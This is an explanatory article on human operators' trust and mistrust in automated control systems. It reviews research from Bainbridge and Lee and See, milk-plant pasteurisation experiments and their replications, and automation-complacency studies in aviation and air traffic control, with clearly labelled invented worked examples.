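# Operator trust and mistrust in computerised control systems: effects on human performance and safety-critical error

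## What operator trust is and how it can lead to error

Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. Examples are an autopilot and the controller that holds a chemical reactor at a set temperature. Most such systems in safety-critical work still have an operator, a person in charge who watches the process and can take it over. Operator trust is this person's attitude to the automation, roughly how far they expect it to help them achieve their goals when they cannot be sure that it will.

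Trust matters for safety because it influences when operators leave automation alone, check it or switch it off. Operators have made errors both by trusting automation too much and by trusting it too little. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review by Lee and See, cites pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not intervene while it crashed their Airbus A320. It also cites paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost any benefit the controllers offered.

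### From controller to supervisor

In manual control, the operator works inside the control loop, reading a gauge, moving a valve and reading the gauge again. Once a computer runs that loop, the operator sets the goal, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) called this work supervisory control in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council. It covers starting, monitoring and adjusting a process that a machine otherwise controls. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, who turn a supervisor's general directives into detailed action and report back in summary.

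The workshop report divides the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene if necessary, and learn from the result. (Sheridan's short essay *Automation* makes diagnosing problems a separate step.) The division of work between operators and automation varies from plant to plant. In the nuclear power stations of the time, electronics responded to extreme abnormalities by triggering emergency measures, such as inserting boron rods or injecting coolant at high pressure. The operators had to take the follow-up actions, and they managed less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

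In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that supervising a system can be a good deal harder than controlling it. Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them from the system by automating whatever they know how to automate. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" for which nobody may have planned much support. These tend to be the awkward cases, and the automation has taken away the routine work on which the operator used to practise.

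Manual skill declines first. Experienced process operators can move a plant smoothly to a new output level with few adjustments, while under inexperienced operators the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who now only monitors may control the plant like a beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill than average and a lighter workload.

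Operators also gradually lose their knowledge of the plant and their awareness of its present state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators arrived in the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond quickly to a failure has had no such preparation and has to make decisions with very little information.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can copy down figures without taking them in. More fundamentally, if a company installs a computer because it decides faster than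 a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the largest investment in operator training.

"Ironies of Automation" presents an argument rather than an experiment, and Bainbridge wrote chiefly about the process plants of the early 1980s. Much of the argument does not depend on trust. For example, an operator who has lost the skill to run a plant by hand will take over badly however well they judge the automation. Trust affects the earlier decisions about whether to check the automation and whether to take over. Bainbridge expected operators to monitor automation poorly once it had run acceptably for a long time, and later experiments found that people missed failures under those conditions. The paper also describes the opposite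 problem at an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

### From belief to behaviour

The idea that trust might explain such choices goes back to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Lee and See, he proposed in 1975 that trust might mediate relations between people and automation as it does between people. Operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is, a point that the 1984 workshop report made briefly and later work has kept. Sheridan and Hennessy wrote in the report that if a sound system does not look sound, the operator may spend much more time checking its low-level functions, and beyond some point will prefer to do the job by hand.

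Bonnie Muir developed the suggestion into a theory in papers of 1987 and 1994. Muir borrowed from the psychology of close relationships, in which trust rests first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith, and argued that trust in a machine grows through similar stages. Research has not supported this order well. *Trust in automation. Part II*, the 1996 report of Muir's experiments with Neville Moray, found that operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

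Most researchers now start from Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions are included because someone who could predict the machine perfectly, or who had nothing at stake, would not need to trust it.

The most important word in Lee and See's definition is "attitude". Other authors had defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is an intention, or as the state of having done so. Lee and See objected that such definitions combine things with different causes. If trust meant leaving the autopilot on, a pilot who left it on because they were too busy to fly by hand would count as trusting it. To separate attitudes from intentions and behaviour, Lee and See adopted a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin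 Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

An operator who uses an automatic pump controller forms beliefs about it from watching it, from training and displays, and from what colleagues say. These beliefs concern the controller's performance (how reliably it has held the flow so far), its process (how it works and whether its method suits the present conditions) and its purpose (what the designers built it for). Trust develops from these beliefs, but it is partly a feeling and need not follow from any calculation. It leads to an intention, perhaps to leave the pump on automatic during start-up, and then to reliance, the behaviour of actually leaving the task to the automation. What counts as reliance depends on the machine. *How Can I Trust You?* describes a car that steers itself and monitors the road,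 where reliance means keeping the system on and paying less attention to the driving.

How much operators rely on a system in turn affects what they believe about it. An operator can observe a pump controller at work only while it is switched on, so one who mistrusts it and switches to manual control no longer sees evidence that might change their mind. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust does not recover fully after a fault has gone.

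Trust is therefore two steps away from behaviour, and other factors can intervene at each step. Self-confidence, the operator's belief in their ability to do the task by hand, affects the intention they form. With the same modest trust in a controller, a confident operator may take over while a nervous one leaves it running. In Lee's (1992) *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, people rated their trust and self-confidence while running a simulated pasteurisation plant. These ratings, with an allowance for each person's standing bias, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in their use of three automatic controllers. Self-confidence can also be badly wrong. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid, even though the experimenters had modelled the aid's performance on the participants'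 own so that the two were equal.

Workload can also raise or lower reliance without changing trust. An overloaded operator may accept help from a system they have doubts about, or may decide that setting up the automation is more trouble than doing the task. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of how people follow automated advice, describes how harder tasks may lead people to rely more on automation. The automation is also likely to make more errors on these tasks, however, and trust falls if people see them.

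Operators' trust in automation can differ from their reliance on it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators each complete four trials of about five minutes. The aviators managed four simulated cockpit tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation, either on their own initiative or when prompted. They completed a questionnaire on their general readiness to trust automation and, after every trial, another on their trust in this system. Neither score predicted how much they used the automation, but the type of task did. They handed over resource management on their own initiative in 59 of 68 cases, and communications in only 25 of 68. Aviators who felt more loaded were also more likely to accept a prompt.

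With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect of trust. Changing the automation's reliability between 70% and 90% made no detectable difference to its use either, so perhaps five minutes was too short for people to learn how well the system worked. But the result is consistent with other research. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and their use of automation or agreement with it. The weighted average was 0.15, which means that differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour, though individual correlations varied widely, from −0.23 to 0.71. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reported that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised actual dependence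 on the automation.

Lee's model accounted for more than 60%, compared with Patton's 2%, largely because the two figures measure different things. Lee followed the same people over time and included self-confidence and personal bias in the model, while Patton's average mostly compares one person with another. An operator may switch to manual control whenever their own trust drops, even if trusting people as a group use automation no more than wary people do. Neither figure makes it possible to infer an operator's trust directly from their behaviour.

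Lack of time can prevent operators from acting on their trust or mistrust. An operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it may have too few seconds to engage it, or may set it up wrongly in the rush. Similarly, an operator who sees that the automation is failing may be unable to take over soon enough. An accident investigator who finds that the crew left the automation on has therefore established reliance, but must still determine whether trust was the reason.

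### How trust can fail to fit the machine

An operator's trust should match what the automation can do, and calibration is how closely the two match. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and mistrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See instead call the shortfall "distrust", and some writers use "mistrust" for misplaced trust of either kind. The questionnaire that the Army aviators filled in after each trial has items for distrust as a feeling, which a person may have whether or not it is warranted.

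An operator can be well calibrated on average and still go wrong, so Lee and See add two more properties. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If a controller's performance ranges from excellent to dreadful and the operator's trust moves only from "good" to "fairly good", resolution is low. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. With high functional specificity, an operator can trust the pump controller and doubt the heater controller. With high temporal specificity, their trust in the pump controller falls under conditions it handles badly and recovers afterwards.

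The standard terms for the resulting behaviour come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, which they linked to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or rejecting automation that would help, and they found that false alarms are a common cause. Abuse is their term for designers and managers automating functions without regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. This is close to Bainbridge's complaint, and it places part of the fault with designers and managers.

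Overtrust often leads to misuse, and mistrust to disuse, but how much operators trust a system does not always determine how they use it. For example, an operator with no time to take over may misuse a system they do not trust at all.

### A worked example

Some invented figures show how much each error can reduce performance. Suppose a plant has 1,000 disturbances in a year, 900 normal and 100 abnormal. The automation handles 95% of the normal ones but only 60% of the abnormal ones, while the operator, working by hand, handles 85% of either kind. The operator can leave every disturbance to the automation, take over every time, or take over only when the disturbance is abnormal.

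| Policy | Failures, normal | Failures, abnormal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always automatic | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Always manual | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Automatic if normal, manual if abnormal | 45 | 15 | 60 |

Switching correctly between automatic and manual control results in 60 failures. Overtrust that keeps the automation on throughout adds 25 failures, all in abnormal conditions. Mistrust that keeps the plant on manual throughout adds 90, all in normal conditions, mainly because normal disturbances are so much more common. Leaving an abnormal disturbance to the automation adds an average of 0.25 failures, compared with 0.10 for taking over a normal one.

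The count also gives every failure equal weight. If a failure in abnormal conditions does ten times the damage, always using automatic control does as much damage as 445 failures in normal conditions, while always using manual control does as much as 285, so manual control becomes the safer of the two. Switching correctly between them is still safest, at 195.

Over the whole year, the automation succeeds 91.5% of the time. An operator who knows this, and knows that their own success rate is 85%, might sensibly decide never to take manual control. Their trust matches the automation's average reliability, but the 25 avoidable failures still occur because the automation succeeds only 60% of the time in abnormal conditions. Their trust lacks temporal specificity. Poor resolution can lead to the same failures. If the operator notices the abnormal conditions but lowers their estimate of the automation's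 success rate only to 88%, the estimate is still above their own 85%, so they leave the automation on.

Operators who trust the automation appropriately can still make poor decisions about when to take over if they misjudge their own ability. Suppose an operator judges the automation correctly in both conditions but believes that they themselves succeed 97% of the time. They will take over everything and have 150 failures. If they instead believe that they succeed 55% of the time, they will take over nothing and have 85 failures.

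The total of 60 also holds only if the operator can always tell an abnormal disturbance from a normal one. If they recognise 80 of the 100 abnormal disturbances and take over, there are 20 fewer failures than if the automation were left on all year. But mistakenly taking over during 180 normal disturbances would add 18 failures. At 200 mistaken takeovers the benefit disappears, and with more than 200 there would be fewer failures if the operator never intervened.

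Bainbridge's point about skill applies to the 85% figure, which is generous for an operator who rarely runs the plant by hand. If lack of practice lowers the operator's success rate in abnormal conditions below 60%, it is better to leave the automation on even in those conditions, although it will fail in 40 cases out of 100.

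## Trust and manual takeover in a simulated milk plant

Much of the evidence on trust and manual takeover comes from experiments in which students ran a simulated milk plant. Bonnie Muir carried out the original experiments in the 1980s and published them with Neville Moray in 1996 as *Trust in automation. Part II*. Moray also supervised John Lee, who used a similar plant for his 1992 thesis. In both projects, the operators could run equipment automatically or by hand, and they rated their trust as they went along. The experimenters could make a pump malfunction on a chosen run, then see how trust changed and whether operators switched to manual control.

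### How the plant works

*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) gives the fullest description of the plant, though of a reprogrammed version used to repeat Muir and Moray's work in Japan. (Jieun Lee and John Lee are different people.) In this version, a pump sends raw milk from a main vat to a heater, and a three-way valve then sorts the milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output vat. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the main vat.

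Operators had to pasteurise as much milk as they could while keeping about 500 litres in the main vat. If the vat ran empty, the plant crashed. Their score was the amount of pasteurised milk divided by all the milk that left the vat.

Operators could control the pump manually by typing in a target flow rate, or leave it on automatic, in which case the computer matched the pump's rate to the flow of incoming milk. The heater had no automatic mode, so operators had to set the flow and temperature of its steam themselves even when the pump was on automatic.

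The original plant was similar, but Jieun Lee could not recover all its settings. Muir and Moray's article gave a sample pump value of 20 litres a second, but its picture of the screen showed 80. Jieun Lee chose 20, and later wondered whether larger numbers had helped the original operators understand the plant. John Lee's version differed more. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes two pumps and a heater that the operator could each switch between automatic and manual control.

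### Faults in the pump and its display

Muir and Moray varied how accurately the pump followed commands and how accurately the screen displayed its flow. The pump and the display could each be accurate, have a constant error, or have a varying error. Combining the three pumps with the three displays gave nine plants, and each operator ran each plant four times.

In the reconstruction, a constant error was 10%. With a constant pump error, an operator who asked for 20 litres a second got 22, and if the display also had a constant error, it showed 24.2. The variable pump error was random, with a standard deviation of 2% of the target, so a request for 20 usually produced between 19.2 and 20.8.

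After every run the operators marked a 100-millimetre line to rate their overall trust in the pump and qualities such as its competence and dependability. Jieun Lee reports that in the original experiment trust was highest with the exact pump, lower with the constant error and lowest with the variable one. Displays produced the same order. This makes sense if operators care about whether they can compensate. When a pump always delivers 10% too much, an operator can ask for about 9% less, but no fixed correction works for an error that changes from moment to moment. Trust also grew over repeated runs with the exact pump and the constant error, but not with the variable error.

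More surprisingly, any sign of incompetence reduced trust, including faults that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Lower trust may be reasonable even when the automation is still doing its job, because an operator who sees a harmless fault cannot be sure that the next one will be harmless too. Whether it is reasonable depends on how well small faults predict serious ones, which the experimenters decided in the simulation. In a real plant, the risk is that operators will reject a working controller because of a faulty gauge.

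Muir and Moray also found that distrust of one function of a component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but did not spread to an independent automatic component in the same plant or to other systems. The independent component was probably the three-way valve, since Jieun Lee left the valve out of the replication, saying that the original experiment had found no significant effect there.

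Mistrust may spread within a component simply because operators are confused about which part is at fault. If an operator asks for 20 and the screen shows 22, either the pump or the display could be wrong, and it is reasonable to doubt both until there is other evidence. In Jieun Lee's first replication, nine of the twelve operators noticed errors but could not say how the pump errors differed from the display errors.

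Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it, with operators preferring manual control when they distrusted it. However, their operators kept the pump on automatic for only 11.67% of the time on average, so the correlation comes from people who mostly chose manual control. Two later process-control experiments, which Lewandowsky and colleagues reported in *The dynamics of trust* (2000), provide better support. They compared automation with human partners in equivalent situations. In the first experiment, trust was related to handing over tasks in both cases, though less strongly for human partners.

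Operators also watched trusted automation less. John Lee found the same in his fourth experiment, where people checked untrusted controllers more often. He also analysed the order in which they looked at information and found that some sequences were associated with poor performance. Checking untrusted equipment most is a sensible use of limited attention, but a fault in a trusted controller is then likely to go unnoticed for longer.

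### How trust fell and recovered

In a 1992 experiment, Lee and Moray tracked trust over a longer period. Operators completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump stopped responding accurately on trial 26, and another fault occurred on trial 40. According to Yang and colleagues, trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell substantially after each fault.

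The fall did not end with the fault. John Lee reports that the effects of both transient and continuous faults spread over several trials. To describe this, he and Moray needed a model with a memory, in which trust depends on its own previous level as well as on recent events. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give it as:

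T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust on trial t. P is the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input, and F represents a fault. A₁ and A₂ set how strongly performance and faults affect trust. The three φ terms set how much carries over from the previous trial, and a(t) is random variation.

Some invented values show how the equation behaves. Suppose φ₁ is 0.6, a fault takes 2 points off trust, φ₃ is zero and performance stays steady. After a fault that lasts one trial, trust is 2 points below its usual level, then 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4 points below on the next three trials. If the fault continues, trust keeps falling, to 3.2 points below and then 3.9, and settles at 5 below.

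Lee and Moray's operators did not keep losing trust in this way. In Jieun Lee's summary of the experiment, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared and partly recovered while the fault continued. No value of φ₃ can produce both this pattern and the slow recovery from a brief fault. Trust climbs during a lasting fault only if φ₁ + φ₃ is negative, but trust would then be above its old level on the trial after a brief fault. The plant's performance must therefore have contributed to the recovery. Operators may have raised output by learning to work around the bad pump, then trusted the system more because of an improvement they had made themselves.

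The rating instructions asked operators to assess "the plant's performance" by its predictability and dependability and by their faith and trust in it. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024), which quotes the instructions, suggests that this wording may have led operators to tie their trust ratings to performance. That would make the model look better than it should.

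Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object instead that the model doesn't explain why these influences should simply add up. They also think it may apply only to this experiment, because it needs that plant's measures of performance and faults. The basic form has lasted, though. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), a model with a single term for the carry-over of trust still reasonably approximated how people's trust changed.

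Trust also fell more after failures than it rose after successes in a quite different task. Yang and colleagues asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen before, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants chose a picture, saw the advice, made a final choice and then rated their trust, repeating this 40 times. Their trust also depended on whether their own answers were right. A failure by the aid lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong, although the aid had made the same mistake either way. When the aid was right, trust rose more if the participant's first answer had been wrong.

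### Trust against self-confidence

Lee and Moray (1992) studied how their operators responded to faults and suggested that the choice between automatic and manual control depends on both trust and self-confidence. Operators would prefer the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence.

John Lee's second experiment tested the idea with another time-series model. In this model, use of the automatic controllers depended on how trust and self-confidence changed together and on each operator's fixed bias towards automatic or manual control. The model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance.

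In a later model by Gao and Lee, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also describe, an operator's preference for automation is their trust in it minus their self-confidence. On each occasion, trust moves a fixed fraction of the way towards what the operator now believes the automation can do. Self-confidence moves in the same way towards what the operator believes they can do by hand.

Suppose an operator's trust moves one fifth of the way towards the pump's perceived capability after each trial. Trust starts at 8 and self-confidence stays at 6. The pump then develops a fault, and the operator now rates its capability at 3. Trust falls to 7.0 after one bad trial, 6.2 after two and 5.6 after three, so it drops below self-confidence, and the operator takes over, only after the third. An operator with the same ratings but a bias of 1.5 points towards manual control would take over after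 the first. Both operators notice the fault immediately, and any delay in taking over comes from the weight they still give to the pump's good record.

John Lee's percentages describe the whole model, including the biases. If one operator uses manual control throughout and another never does, a fixed bias for each will explain most of the difference between them, even without trust or self-confidence. The percentages therefore do not show how much trust and self-confidence contribute. The biases were still meaningful, however, because they corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation in a third experiment with different faults. The model also described how operators used the automation in that experiment.

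More recent work supports the comparison, mostly in other tasks. Patton ran three experiments, one on managing a warehouse and two on identifying hostile ships. In the warehouse task, people with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. The first ship experiment found the same relation, although Patton measured both attitudes only at the end. Making the warehouse task harder changed neither people's use of the automation nor their self-confidence, which is consistent with difficulty affecting use partly through self-confidence. In the last experiment, use of the automation was also related to people's perceived workload.

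The evidence from the milk plant itself is weaker. In Jieun Lee's second replication, ten operators each ran the nine plants once and rated their trust and self-confidence, which gave 90 cases. They had the pump on automatic 31% of the time when trust was higher than self-confidence and 25% of the time when self-confidence was higher. This difference is in the predicted direction but small. The number of manual pump adjustments differed more, at 19 and 45 respectively. In the eight cases where the two ratings were equal, automatic use was lowest, at 18%, although under the theory it should fall between the other two.

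Trust and self-confidence were also positively correlated in that study, at about 0.6, which makes their effects hard to separate. Some operators who had relied on the automatic pump in training switched to manual when the main experiment began, failed repeatedly because they lacked the skill, and went back to automatic. They gave very low trust ratings, even though the failures came from their own control of the pump.

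### What the replications found

Jieun Lee worked with Makoto Itoh, Yusuke Yamani, Shelby Long and others to test whether Muir and Moray's findings still held. Lee's thesis includes two of their experiments, one with twelve male students and the other with six female and six male engineering undergraduates. The table compares them with the original.

| | Muir and Moray | All-male replication | Engineering replication |
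|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 6 | 12, of whom 9 analysed | 12, of whom 10 analysed |
| Runs of each plant | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Time with pump on automatic | 11.67% | 63.87% | 26.86% |
| Mean manual pump adjustments | 30.1 | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Mean score | 97.3% | 93.6% | 87.5% |
| Errors that lowered overall trust | Pump and display | Display | Display |
| Best predictor of trust over time | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, but faith at the end of training |

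The replications contradicted the original study most clearly on how trust develops. In Muir's theory, trust rests first on predictability (how consistently the machine acts), then on dependability (whether one can count on it), and finally on faith that it will handle new situations. According to Jieun Lee, Muir and Moray found the reverse, with faith first. That result became widely cited, and it has some appeal, because someone new to a machine has little except faith to go on.

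In the all-male replication, dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at every point. Among the engineering students, it was the best predictor after their first use of the automatic pump, after the first training session and in the error-free plant, but faith was the best predictor at the end of training. In *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, Long, Lee and colleagues report two experiments in which dependability was the best predictor at the start and predictability and faith contributed later. Jieun Lee's analysis of the engineering students draws partly on the same work, so these findings are not all separate evidence.

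The replications show that the order starting with faith is unreliable, but they do not establish another order in its place. Each result comes from testing which of three ratings best predicts a fourth, with six to ten people and ratings that are often closely correlated, so one unusual operator could change which rating predicts best. Dependability's success is also less informative because its item, "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?", is close to asking whether the operator trusts the pump. This wording does not explain why the studies disagree, since Muir and Moray used the English version of the same questionnaire and still found that faith came first.

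An online atlas of replications lists a 2021 article by Jieun Lee and colleagues as a failed replication of *Trust in automation. Part II*. This is fair for the finding about the order in which trust develops, but some of the other findings were replicated.

Operators' trust depended more on what they saw on the screen than on the pump fault that reduced their score. When the display had a variable error, average trust fell from 83 to 75 in the all-male replication and from 84 to 75 among the engineering students, although display errors had no detectable effect on the score in either study. A constant error in the pump reduced the score (to about 84%, compared with 90% for an exact pump, in the engineering study) but had no detectable effect on overall trust.

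The results partly supported the idea that distrust spreads within a component. Among the engineering students, a variable error in the display lowered trust in the pump's control from 81 to 69, although the display does not affect how the pump responds. The all-male replication found no such effect. Neither study could test whether distrust spreads to independent components, because Jieun Lee asked only about the pump.

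The link between trust and use was much weaker than in the original study. In the all-male replication, the correlation between trust and time on automatic was 0.31, so one accounted for about 10% of the variation in the other. Among the engineering students it was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few people. Competence, meaning whether the pump delivered the requested flow, was also no longer the main influence on trust. In the all-male replication, trust was more closely related to what the questionnaire called responsibility, which included whether the pump kept the vat at the right volume. However, the competence and responsibility ratings were so highly correlated that this difference may not mean much.

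Jieun Lee suggests that participants used automatic control more because people now meet automation everywhere and are readier to use it than students were in the 1980s. But the engineering students, who belonged to the same generation and university as the men in the other replication, used automatic control less than half as much. Lee also suggests that the task made people doubt their own ability, so they left the pump to the computer. Incentives also differed, since Muir and Moray paid a bonus and Lee did not.

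With samples this small, a few individuals could produce most of the difference. Three of the nine men in the all-male analysis used only manual control and three used only automatic. Moving one man from fully manual to fully automatic changes the average by 11 percentage points, so three or four such people would account for the whole gap between the two replications. The statistical test comparing automatic use with the 1996 figure gave a very large result, but it appears to have treated the nine plants as the units of comparison rather than the people who ran them. It shows that these particular groups behaved differently but provides little evidence about whether their generations differ.

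The analyses also left out the people whose plants crashed, three men in one study and two engineering students in the other, since a crashed run has incomplete data. This omission matters for safety because those five may have trusted the automation too much or insisted on manual control without the skill for it.

Student operators differ from professionals in ways that could change the results. The engineering students averaged four and a half training sessions before the experiment, and their mistakes wasted only simulated milk. Jieun Lee observed that the students, who had been told to reach a score of 80%, made little effort to understand how the plant worked. A professional operator has to understand the process and cannot ignore small errors so easily. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied trust in a real railway automation system. Jieun Lee notes that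 predictability was one of the factors that mattered to the professional operators in that study.

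## Missed failures when automation is usually right

An operator of the milk plant who overlooked a faulty pump would soon see the level in the vat change. Many automated systems give operators no such second chance to notice a fault. If an automatic monitor misses a fault in an aircraft engine, no alarm sounds, and nobody learns of the fault unless the crew also happen to be checking the gauges.

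Aviation specialists used to attribute such lapses to complacency, a kind of self-satisfaction in which the pilot assumes without good reason that the system is fine and stops being vigilant. Because this state of mind is hard to measure, experimenters define automation complacency by its effect, which is poorer detection of malfunctions when automation does a task than when people do it by hand. They attribute the difference to too little monitoring. Researchers still dispute that explanation and how large a part trust plays.

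### Constant and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence of this effect. Forty people worked at a flight simulation on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. They had to keep a moving marker on target, manage the fuel and watch the engine gauges for malfunctions, all at the same time. The first two tasks were manual. An automatic routine did most of the third, but participants had to spot and respond to any malfunction it missed.

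For some participants, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant at either 88% or a little over half. For the others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability detected 33% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while those with varying reliability detected 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes under automatic control.

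Parasuraman and colleagues also had people monitor the gauges with nothing else to do. They then detected nearly every malfunction, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So malfunctions were easy to recognise, and half an hour of watching did not wear people out. They missed malfunctions when they also had two manual tasks to do. In an earlier simulation of air traffic control, where watching the screen was the whole job, detection also did not decline when a computer helped to pick out possible conflicts between aircraft.

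Out of 100 malfunctions, the routine with constant high reliability missed 12. If participants caught a third of those, 8 went unnoticed. The varying routine missed about 30 on average, but participants caught about 25 of them, leaving about 5. By this rough estimate, fewer malfunctions went unnoticed with the varying routine, even though the routine itself missed more. The estimate assumes that the 33% detection rate applies to both high and low constant reliability. The best combination would have been the 88% routine with operators as alert as those in the varying group, who would have missed about 2 malfunctions.

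The comparison suggests that designers cannot estimate a supervised system's safety by adding a fixed allowance for human backup to the automation's reliability, because the operator's performance as a backup changes with the automation. This does not justify making an aircraft system less reliable to keep the crew alert.

### Single failures and experienced operators

The routine in these sessions failed far more often than real equipment does, missing one malfunction in eight even at its best. People who see that many failures have many chances to learn that they need to check, whereas a pilot may go years without seeing one.

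Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman came closer to the pilot's situation in 1996 by making the automation fail just once in a 30-minute session, either near the beginning or near the end. Many of the participants who had other tasks to do missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss a late one. The vigilance studies cited by Bainbridge would also predict this decline over time, so automation may not be its only cause. The design also requires many participants to estimate a detection rate with any precision, because people know after the first failure that the system can fail, so each person supplies only one yes-or-no result.

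Professionals mostly did not do much better than students, even though monitoring is a large part of their work. General aviation pilots doing similar tasks also missed malfunctions that the automation had missed. In 2005, Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The aid helped the controllers while it worked, but when it missed a conflict, fewer of them noticed the conflict than when they had no aid.

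*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, concluded that complacency occurs in both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also confirmed that workload matters, because complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated one. These findings make it hard to blame missed failures on weak character or a lack of professionalism, as the everyday meaning of "complacency" does. However, the experts in these studies worked in simulators, where a missed conflict has no consequences, and they may be more careful at work.

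### Looking without noticing

If complacency means too little monitoring, it should affect where people look. Metzger and Parasuraman recorded the controllers' eye movements and found that those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often, as would be expected if people stop checking the raw information once an aid is checking it for them.

Looking at the gauges less often cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the usual version of the flight simulation, the gauges and the tracking task are in separate parts of the screen, so people have to look away from the tracking to see the gauges. In 1997, Duley and colleagues laid the automated monitoring task over the manual tracking task on a single display. Participants then had the gauges in front of them the whole time they were tracking, but still missed failures of the automation.

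The participants were looking in the right direction but not attending to what was there. People can miss even conspicuous things this way when another task occupies them. Clutter could also explain the result, because overlaying two tasks makes it harder to see that a pointer has moved out of range. A gauge can also be within view but outside the small area that the eye sees sharply. Neither possibility supports moving gauges closer to the pilot's line of sight as a cure for complacency.

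Duley's result also limits what an eye tracker can establish. Few glances at the gauges are good evidence that the operator was not monitoring them, but frequent glances do not show whether the operator took anything in.

### How much checking is enough

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised the more basic objection that a missed failure does not prove complacency. An operator with several things to watch must look away from each of them most of the time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To prove complacency, they argued, an experimenter must work out how often an optimal observer would check the display and show that the operator checked it less often.

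An invented example shows what the experimenter would need to know. Suppose that a system has 20 malfunctions in ten minutes and that the automation corrects most of them. Any malfunction it misses remains visible for ten seconds and then disappears. The operator looks at the gauges at regular intervals of T seconds, and each glance costs 1 point because it interrupts the manual tasks. Each malfunction that nobody notices costs 100 points. If the automation misses N malfunctions in the ten minutes, the expected total cost, for intervals of ten seconds or longer, is:

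C(T) = 600/T + 100N(1 − 10/T)

The first term is the loss from glancing, and the second is the loss from malfunctions that start and end between glances. Looking more often than every ten seconds would be wasted effort, since a ten-second interval already catches every malfunction.

| Interval between glances | Cost if automation is 50% reliable | Cost if 90% reliable | Cost if 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
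| 10 seconds | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 seconds | 530 | 130 | 40 |
| Never looks | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |

With 50% reliability, the operator does best to look every ten seconds. The best interval is still ten seconds at 90% reliability, although the automation misses only a fifth as many malfunctions. It changes only when reliability passes 97%. The operator then does best never to look, because the drawbacks of looking outweigh the benefits.

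The example supports Moray and Inagaki's point. An operator who never checks the 99% reliable automation detects none of its failures but is still behaving optimally, while one who checks the 90% reliable automation every 20 seconds detects half of its failures but is sampling too little. Comparing only their detection rates would wrongly suggest that the first operator is the one at fault.

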